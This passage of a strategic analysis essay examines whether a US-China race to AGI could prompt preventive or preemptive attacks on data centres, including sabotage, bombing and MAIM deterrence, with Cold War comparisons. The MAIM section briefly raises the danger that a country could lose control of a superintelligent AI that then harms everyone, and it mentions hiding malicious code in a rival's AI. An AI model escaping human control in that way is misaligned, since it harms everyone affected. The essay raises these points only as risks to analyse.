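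Strategists still disagree about how much protection is enough. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, argue that a country needs only a force that can survive an attack and inflict unacceptable damage in return, and that anything beyond this can look like preparation for a first strike. Brendan Green and Austin Long, whom they cite for the opposing view, think that such forces are more vulnerable than most people assume and that competing for the ability to destroy them can be rational.

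## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI breakthrough?

A preventive attack over AGI would rest on Kenney's 1950 argument that a country should fight a rival before the rival grows much stronger. But Kenney wanted to attack a country that could barely hit back. The United States and China, which lead the world in AI, can already strike each other with nuclear weapons. Either could expect a war now to be about as bad as anything it fears later, unless it thinks it can stop the other's AI programme without starting a general war.

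The people most worried about this are mainly concerned with what might follow AGI. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation could help build a better one, and progress might speed up in what some writers call an intelligence explosion. The result could be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The first country to build it might gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use this term for the ability to get one's way through every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that any country could achieve such an advantage.

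### What leaders would have to believe

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked how rapid progress towards AGI would affect relations between states. Their framework, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, has four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well a preventive attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The 1950 comparison of war now with war later involved much the same factors.

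The risk of attack depends on how large, fast and lasting the shift in power would be. A large shift that took twenty years would give the weaker country time to catch up. A sudden one would matter less if the weaker country could copy the leader's system within months. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come quickly and the first country's lead to last.

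All of these beliefs could be wrong. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power. For some tasks, AGI might cost more than other methods. A decisive military advantage would also require a way to avoid nuclear retaliation. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. But Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every missile at once, which could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

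However, leaders act on what they believe. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, their uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it might also discourage them from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

The risk of attacking a rival depends mostly on how it might retaliate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

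Leaders would also have to expect the stronger rival to attack them or make intolerable demands. Patell and Guest focus on the fear that the United States would use its advantage to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that American promises could fully reassure a government that was certain it would soon be at America's mercy. A country with overwhelming power could break its word with little risk, and its leaders' aims might change once they had that power.

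Real governments are less certain than that, which makes reassurance more useful. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 percent chance that it would then destroy their government. (These figures, like those in the examples below, are invented.) The chance of all three is 10 percent. If American restraint lowered the last figure to 20 percent, the chance of all three would fall to 5 percent, and an attack that risked nuclear war would be much harder to justify.

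Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low. They thought a country was more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The abstract of a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which need not lead to war.

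One possible reason for this difference is that a country with AGI would already know what the AGI could do, and might expect it to protect the country from retaliation. A country without AGI would be attacking a stronger opponent over a threat that had not yet appeared. The Americans who wanted a preventive war in 1950 also belonged to the country that was ahead.

Burdette and three colleagues later reached a similar conclusion. They considered six ways AI might lead to war, including preventive war, and thought none was likely to trigger a major war directly. According to RAND, this was partly because leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, and partly because nuclear deterrence discourages aggression.

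### The American lead and what leaders believe in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best American models were months ahead of the best Chinese ones. American export controls have left China short of computing power, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), and some Chinese developers try to compensate by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Outsiders can compare only the models they can test, so the gap between the laboratories' unreleased models could be larger or smaller.

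A lead of several months matters more the faster AI is improving. If capabilities doubled every six months, a country six months ahead would have AI twice as capable as its rival's. If an intelligence explosion cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make its AI 64 times as capable. A rival that tolerates a six-month gap now could therefore find the same gap alarming during an intelligence explosion.

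American leaders talk as if winning the AI race matters. Rendall and colleagues record that President Donald Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach AGI. But Trump has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chips to China, a decision that researchers at CNAS think threatens a key American advantage. A president who believed that a Chinese breakthrough would leave the United States at Beijing's mercy would have had a strong reason to refuse the sales.

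Chinese leaders seem less focused on AGI. CNAS found in August 2026 that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. Earlier that year, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports showed Chinese experts expecting a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. In October, Rendall and colleagues also judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

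These are outsiders' interpretations, and Chinese leaders may say something different in private. They may also see a threat where Washington intends none. Private American companies are building the most advanced systems, but Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's work as an extension of American state power.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a country racing to superintelligence runs a significant risk of war with another great power unless its rivals don't understand how important superintelligence is, don't know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. Secrecy offers the United States little protection, because several companies openly say they want to build AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. If Katzke and Futerman are right, peace currently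 depends on Chinese leaders doubting that superintelligence is near or decisive, or believing that they can catch up. The danger would be greatest if they concluded at about the same time that superintelligence was near and decisive and that they could not catch up.

### Theft, sabotage and bombing

A government that feared losing the race could steal its rival's AI, sabotage it or bomb the data centres where it runs, though only bombing would be an obvious act of war.

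Suppose the United States will reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If China stole the finished American model and had enough chips to run it, it could also have AGI at 24 months. A cyberattack that delayed the American programme by three months would still leave the United States three months ahead. Bombing that delayed it by twelve months would put China six months ahead if American retaliation did not delay the Chinese programme. If retaliation delayed China by more than six months, China would have started a war and the United States would still reach AGI first.

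| Method | What it could achieve | Main obstacle | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Lets the weaker country catch up | A stolen model is of limited use without enough chips | Low |
| Cyber sabotage | Delays or corrupts the rival's work | The damage may be small or temporary | Moderate, and higher if the damage is serious |
| Bombing | Could cause a long delay | Many targets, and some may be underground | Very high |

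Theft is different because it doesn't slow the rival down. Delaney suggests that if the weaker country could still steal the leader's models well into an intelligence explosion, the gap might never grow large enough to give the leader a decisive advantage. The weaker country would then have much less reason to attack. But China's shortage of computing power might leave it behind even with the same model.

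One advantage of cyber sabotage is that states already carry out cyberattacks on one another without going to war. An attacker might quietly degrade a training run, the long computation that produces a model. It might also hide malicious code in the system, or just claim to have done so. Delaney notes that this could make the United States afraid to trust its own AI for military work.

States have rarely achieved much strategically through cyber operations. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that most publicly known operations have fallen short of expectations. The main limit has been a shortage of experts, which AI could ease. A country with very capable AI might therefore be better at sabotaging its rival's programme, but also at defending its own.

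An attacker would face a problem like the one SAC had with Soviet airfields. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is still concentrated enough to be fairly easy to damage. But the leading country could move its work underground or spread it over many sites. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that an attack would achieve less.

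At the extreme, a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could burn out electronics across the continental United States and, by Delaney's estimate, set AI development back by years. Such an attack would also cripple the power grid, and an American president could hardly treat it as a limited strike on computers.

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack is weak evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to bombs on its own territory. It might be more relevant if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, because attacking AI infrastructure would then be a smaller escalation.

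### Stokes on strikes against Chinese data centres

In *Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS paper, Jacob Stokes wants Washington to think through its options before a surprise breakthrough brings China close to AGI ahead of the United States. He thinks the government should consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. The strikes could come before China had AGI, which would make them preventive. Officials would have to choose targets and weapons, decide what intelligence would justify an attack, and weigh the risk of a general war.

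Stokes is asking for preparation and has not called for an attack. His report's summary recommends an exercise to work out when and how Washington might try to keep China from reaching AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets there first. The summary does not mention bombing, and according to Futurism, Stokes acknowledged that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries.

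William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking data centres over their possible future uses the height of recklessness, and warned that it could start a war between two nuclear powers. In 1950, Anderson had argued that building a force for an eventual attack was already an act of war. Hartung's objection is even stronger against attacking AI data centres than against Anderson's argument, because an atomic bomb has few uses except as a weapon or a threat, while the same data centre can serve hospitals, businesses and the armed forces.

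An exercise might still be useful, since it could show officials that a strike would fail. But if China learned that the United States was choosing targets, it might hide its programme or prepare to strike first. The American planners of 1954 feared that the Soviet Union would prepare to strike first if it thought the United States intended to attack.

### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

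In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that such threats could prevent a race. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dares to start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

The argument is that a country racing alone to superintelligence would endanger its rivals, because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it, in which case the AI might harm everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a country that expected this would not race. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a stable arrangement would require clear procedures for escalation, data centres built away from cities, and openness about AI infrastructure.

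*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some support to their prediction. It models the contest as a game between the United States and China. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. Suppose each country scores 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do, while a lone saboteur scores 4 and its victim 0. A country that chooses sabotage then scores 4 instead of 3 if its rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival also chooses sabotage. Both therefore choose sabotage and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each by cooperating.

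Root found that adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes to his model made the rivalry worse, but shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. His result is less encouraging for MAIM than it may seem, because the two countries in his basic model actually sabotage each other, while deterrence succeeds only if the threat makes sabotage unnecessary.

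Critics doubt that the threat would work like nuclear deterrence. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that AI development has no line that everyone can recognise as clearly as a nuclear attack. A country could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, and no single step would seem worth a war. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also treats a clear red line and a credible threat as conditions for deterrence, and finds that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stability.

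Delaney, who reviewed the debate, gives two answers to this objection. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before the alliance shot it down, but the uncertainty still makes Russia more careful. A country could also begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show its rival where the limits were and leave time to negotiate.

Mazarr raises a harder problem, which he had also discussed with two RAND colleagues in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. The threat of attack could also encourage a country to hurry, because it might be able to block the attack if it reached superintelligence before the attack came. Mazarr adds that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could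 win by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because none would let a rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. They also argue that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. On this view, governments can only try to make the threats more stable. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of deliberately building trust.

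The two sides also expect different kinds of progress. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no country will face a single moment of defeat. If he is right, MAIM is a dangerous response to a problem that may never arise. If progress is sudden, his promises of restraint would be much harder to believe, and Hendrycks and Khoja would better predict how frightened governments would behave.

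Delaney has tried to estimate how likely that prediction is to come true. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that all of this will happen.

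His estimate includes cyberattacks that might never lead to war, so it is not directly comparable with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war is unlikely. The chance that China acts and the United States refuses to back down is more worrying, at about 17 percent on his numbers. Both estimates depend heavily on whether Chinese leaders will come to expect to lose nearly all their power. If the chance of that is 30 percent instead of 70 percent, the first estimate falls from 25 percent to 11 percent, and the second from 17 percent to 7 percent.

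## Could an AI rivalry move from prevention to striking on warning?

A contest over AI between the United States and China cannot exactly repeat the American shift from preventive war to preemption, because both countries can already retaliate with nuclear weapons. It could still lead to preemption if either country believed that an attack was about to destroy something it could not do without. Data centres are the obvious example, but the danger would be greater if the attack threatened nuclear forces that AI had made easier to find.

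### The conditions of the 1950s

Five conditions pushed American planners towards preemption. An AI rivalry meets some of them much better than others.

| Condition | United States and Soviet Union, mid-1950s | United States and China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival can hit back | More each year | Yes, with nuclear weapons |
| One's own assets are vulnerable | Bombers on open airfields were | Data centres are; well-hidden nuclear forces are much less so |
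| Striking first gains a lot | Possibly, if SAC caught the bombers on the ground | Some delay to the rival's AI, but little protection from its missiles |
| Warning is ambiguous | Yes | Yes, and AI training leaves fewer visible signs than bombers did |
| Time to decide is short | Hours, or about a day | Perhaps months before an AI breakthrough, minutes in a missile attack, possibly none in a cyberattack |

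The comparison with the early Cold War fails most clearly on retaliation. The American case for preventive war weakened as the Soviet Union built more nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China face no similar change. A shift from prevention to preemption would therefore need another cause, such as a new weakness in one country's own forces.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would leave the nuclear stalemate in place, and that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against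 invasion. Before the nuclear age, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a powerful ally.

He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker, which limits what a country with AGI could demand of its rivals. Leaders who thought their survival was at stake might also accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

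### Warning of a breakthrough and warning of an attack

An American president might receive a report that a Chinese laboratory will, within six weeks, finish an AI system that can improve itself without human help, or a report that Chinese forces will attack American data centres tonight. Both would feel like warnings and leave little time, but only the report of an attack could justify preemption. A strike in response to the first report would be preventive, because the president would be acting on a forecast of what China might do with its new system.

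Suppose each report is 90 percent likely to be right, and there is a 20 percent chance that China would use the new system to attack or subjugate the United States. (These figures, like those in the examples below, are invented.) The report of a breakthrough then implies an 18 percent chance of the disaster the president fears, while the report of an attack implies a 90 percent chance.

The targets would differ too. The United States would have to hit Chinese data centres to stop the breakthrough, whereas to stop the attack it would have to hit the missiles, drones or computers about to carry it out, much as SAC's blunting task was aimed at bombers. An official who calls bombing a data centre "preemptive" is probably describing a preventive attack with a short deadline. Even opponents of such attacks commonly use the word this way. Mazarr, for example, proposes that the two governments formally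 promise not to "preempt" each other's AI progress, which would be a promise not to attack preventively.

The two kinds of warning would be harder to tell apart if leaders expected a rival to attack as soon as its system was ready. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, from RAND, raises the possibility of AI that finds enough weaknesses in an enemy's defences to allow a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike disarms the victim. If China were about to gain this ability, an American official might see the end of a training run as equivalent to loading bombs. The official would still be inferring intention from capability, as Anderson did in 1950.

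One crisis could involve both kinds of attack. If Chinese leaders hit American airfields because aircraft there were about to bomb their data centres, they would be preempting a preventive attack. Karl Mueller of RAND, who also contributed to the volume, regards preventive attack as the path to war most relevant to the AGI race. But he also considers the possibility that a government might attack a rival's offensive forces to protect its own AI, and warns that such an attack between the United States and China could set off a major war.

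### What anyone could see in time

In the 1950s a spy plane could photograph bombers gathering at an airfield if it passed over at the right time. Today a satellite can photograph a large data centre whenever the sky is clear, but the picture will not show whether the chips inside are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running AI systems that do research. A laboratory can also use a model internally for months before announcing it. If a spy learned of the model in the third month, the warning would come after the breakthrough, and the model might already have helped to build its successor.

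CNAS acknowledges that AGI's arrival may not be a distinct or observable event. It recommends that the US government find a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. Tracking inputs such as chips would be a bit like counting Soviet bombers. It would help officials judge a rival's strength, but they would learn little about what the rival was going to do that week.

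Two other contributors to the RAND and Perry World House volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, expect breakthroughs to become public fairly quickly because private companies have strong commercial reasons to reveal them. That may change if governments take over the work or companies keep their best models for themselves. Inspections would be a poor substitute because, Vaynman and Volpe argue, verifying limits on AI would probably require access to algorithms, training data and plans for using them, which neither government would want a rival to see. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because visiting a power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

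They would prefer an agreement among the leading states and companies to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. This might help an analyst judge whether a rival was preparing an attack, but it would not reveal a breakthrough at a civilian laboratory, where the same model could later be put to civilian or military use.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage also disagree about whether reaching AGI sooner would help. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which neither side knows how close the other is, so a quicker and more open race could prevent miscalculation. Brundage expects competition at that speed to make companies and governments cut corners, increasing the risk of accidents, misuse or war. Much of Kreps's argument depends on openness, because a fast race in secret would leave leaders just as uncertain and give them less time to check what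 they heard.

Preparations for a large missile attack on data centres would probably be visible in the traditional ways, but a cyberattack might give no warning, and its victims might not recognise it even afterwards. Fearon points out that when a military system fails, its owners may not know whether an enemy has broken into it or it has malfunctioned. He thinks this could make war slightly less likely, because commanders who distrust their own systems will be reluctant to start complicated operations. During a crisis, though, the same doubt could be dangerous, because officers might mistake a fault in an early-warning network for the start of an attack.

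### Airfields and data centres

On 1 March 2026, a day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (Fortune, 2026). Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power at the sites. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that firefighting also caused water damage in some places.

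Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into physically separate zones so that one failure will not take down the rest. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Customers lost access to banking, payment and other services, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

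Two days later, Amazon had still not restored full service, and it told customers to expect a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran then hit the sites again. By the time of an uneasy truce, Amazon expected repairs to take several more months, according to *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware).

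Iran was already at war, so these attacks were neither preventive nor preemptive. They are mainly evidence of how easily drones can disable data centres and how long the damage can last. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, according to the newsletter article *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. The attacks are weaker evidence about AI development, because Anthropic would still have had Claude even if all three buildings had burned down.

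A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. They fit on a few disk drives, and engineers can keep copies in several countries. An attacker would have to destroy every copy to destroy the model. Research knowledge is even harder to destroy, because it is spread among many people and some of it is published. Mueller lists assassination and threats against researchers as possible forms of preventive attack, but killing some researchers would not erase what their colleagues knew.

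Computing power is the easiest of these to destroy and the hardest to replace. Suppose an attack disables 80 percent of a country's AI computing power for six months, and research slows in proportion. The country loses 4.8 months of work, and a rival that was three months behind is now 1.8 months ahead, provided that nobody attacks the rival's data centres in return. If the country had spread its chips over more sites, so that the same attack disabled only 30 percent of them, it would lose 1.8 months of work and keep a lead of 1.2 months. The loss might be smaller if researchers dropped their least useful experiments, or larger if the attack destroyed the only site big enough for the next training run.

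The comparison with airfields also fails because a data centre cannot be launched against an enemy. A Soviet bomber on the ground could have been over an American city the next day, and its crew could have saved it by taking off. A company that learned missiles were heading for its data centre could copy the latest weights elsewhere and evacuate the staff, but neither step would harm the attacker. A government that fears for its data centres therefore has less reason to shoot first than SAC had when it feared for its bombers.

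Secret access to an enemy's computers is more like a bomber on the ground, because it can be used in an attack but may soon be lost. Fearon considers AI that could find every route an enemy has used to break into a country's systems. A government that expected its rival to have such AI within weeks might be tempted to use its secret access while it still could. Because the rival's progress would set the deadline, the attack would be preventive unless the government also believed that the rival was about to strike.

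### Could AI make nuclear forces vulnerable again?

Missile submarines and mobile launchers survive mainly because an enemy cannot find them all. According to RAND, AGI could upset the military contest between "hiders" and "finders". AI might, for instance, combine satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted signals well enough to track weapons that human analysts could not find. The forces that made it safe to wait in the later Cold War would then start to become vulnerable to a first strike, as parked bombers were in 1954.

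Fearon doubts that AGI could make a disarming strike reliable. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned, and nobody could rehearse the operation against the real enemy. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, who argues that combining so much sensor data may be beyond any computer, and that decoys can make the problem harder almost without limit.

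Even very high accuracy might not be enough. If a country has 200 nuclear weapons in separate places and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 percent. On average, two would survive. If the chance for each weapon were 99.9 percent, there would still be an 18 percent chance that at least one survived. These calculations assume that the failures are independent, but a single error in the software that identified the launchers could let many more survive.

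The defender would also have time to respond, because new weapons and sensors need factories, training and testing even if AI designs them quickly. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them. He considers a perfect missile defence even less likely than a perfect first strike. If a country did build such a defence, its enemies could smuggle small bombs into its cities or send them to its ports in underwater drones.

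Some of these answers would create new dangers. Fearon himself thinks it is dangerous to rely on missiles that receive their targets before launch and need no contact afterward, even though an enemy could not stop them by interfering with signals. A government that discovered a smuggled bomb in one of its cities would probably not believe it was meant as a precaution.

The argument against a perfect strike also does not rule out a useful one. SAC's planned attack in 1955 was far from perfect, yet preemption stayed in American plans for years. Suppose a country would lose 45 million people if it struck first, 48 million if both sides struck at once, and 50 million if it were struck first. By the rule derived earlier from Schelling's problem, it should strike only if it is at least 96 percent sure that an attack is coming. If AI helped it find many of its rival's launchers, cutting its losses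 to 15 million if it struck first and 32 million if both sides struck at once, the threshold would fall to 45 percent.

Fifteen million deaths would still be a catastrophe, and no sensible leader would start a war on those terms in peacetime. In a crisis, however, 45 percent is low enough for a misread exercise or a software fault to matter. Fearon likewise thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely, and worries more about each side fearing the other in an intense crisis or the early stages of a war. Such mutual fear is the most plausible way for AI to bring back the dangers of the 1950s.

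Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. This could happen even if the rival's technology did not work, as long as the state's leaders believed it did. If the rival had no plan to attack, the strike would be preventive. The fear could also lead the state to put its missiles on higher alert, which would make a later crisis more dangerous for both sides.

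### Would the Rideout strategy remove the reason to strike?

Riding out an attack was the Cold War alternative to striking on warning. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply the idea to AI. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, which may change quickly. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the race takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible. It is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

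Making American data centres more resilient would weaken the case for a preventive attack on them. Burdette and Demelash recommend hardening and dispersal, and Mueller also listed shooting down incoming weapons and hiding or disguising important sites. But most of the cost comes at the start, and an attacker can look for any remaining weak point. The companies that own the data centres may also refuse to pay for protection that slows their work. Resilience would do less to discourage cyberattacks, because an attack that costs very little may be worth trying even if it will probably fail.

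Building the protection could itself create a deadline for attacking. If Chinese leaders thought an attack could delay American AI by a year now, but by only a month once the United States had dispersed its data centres, any who favoured attacking would have a reason to hurry. Soviet leaders faced a similar choice about SAC in the 1950s, although there is no sign that they wanted to use the opportunity.

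Stronger data centres also would not make a rival less afraid of what the United States might do with AGI, and might make it more afraid, because they would protect the American lead. Some people would therefore give up some of that protection and leave AI vulnerable on purpose. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues) describes a future in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". The mutual-sabotage proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also depends on each country being able to disable the other's projects. Mueller acknowledges that vulnerability can reassure a rival, but doubts that the United States could easily arrange it, given the size of its AI industry and the number of private companies involved.

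The strategy would do more to prevent preemption. If the United States could lose many of its data centres and still fight back, a president who received an alarming report could wait to see whether it was true. Countermeasures that kept submarines hidden from AI would also let a president wait after a warning of nuclear attack. Surviving data centres would not threaten the attacker as surviving bombers did, so the United States would need other forces to threaten retaliation. Mazarr recommends similar protective measures and also wants the United States to preserve its ability to retaliate with a wide range of tools.

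Much would depend on which countermeasures the government chose. Better decoys for mobile launchers would threaten nobody. A cyber weapon that could disable Chinese missiles before launch might protect American cities, but it would look to Chinese officers like part of a first strike.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post about the strategy, objects that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a country that rode out the transition might only postpone its defeat. Reinforcing its data centres with concrete would not protect it from a rival that had already gained a decisive advantage. But if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, falling behind would be much less dangerous than this objection assumes, and a country in that position would have less reason to attack.

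Beliefs about that danger have already affected how people behaved in a RAND crisis exercise, *Infinite Potential*, in which players had to respond to the possibility that China would reach AGI first. Players considered measures that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable more or less seriously depending on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain.

Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's power to transform war. He admits that the US government has little control over this, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims when seeking investment. He also recommends talks with China about shared risks. According to CNAS, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.
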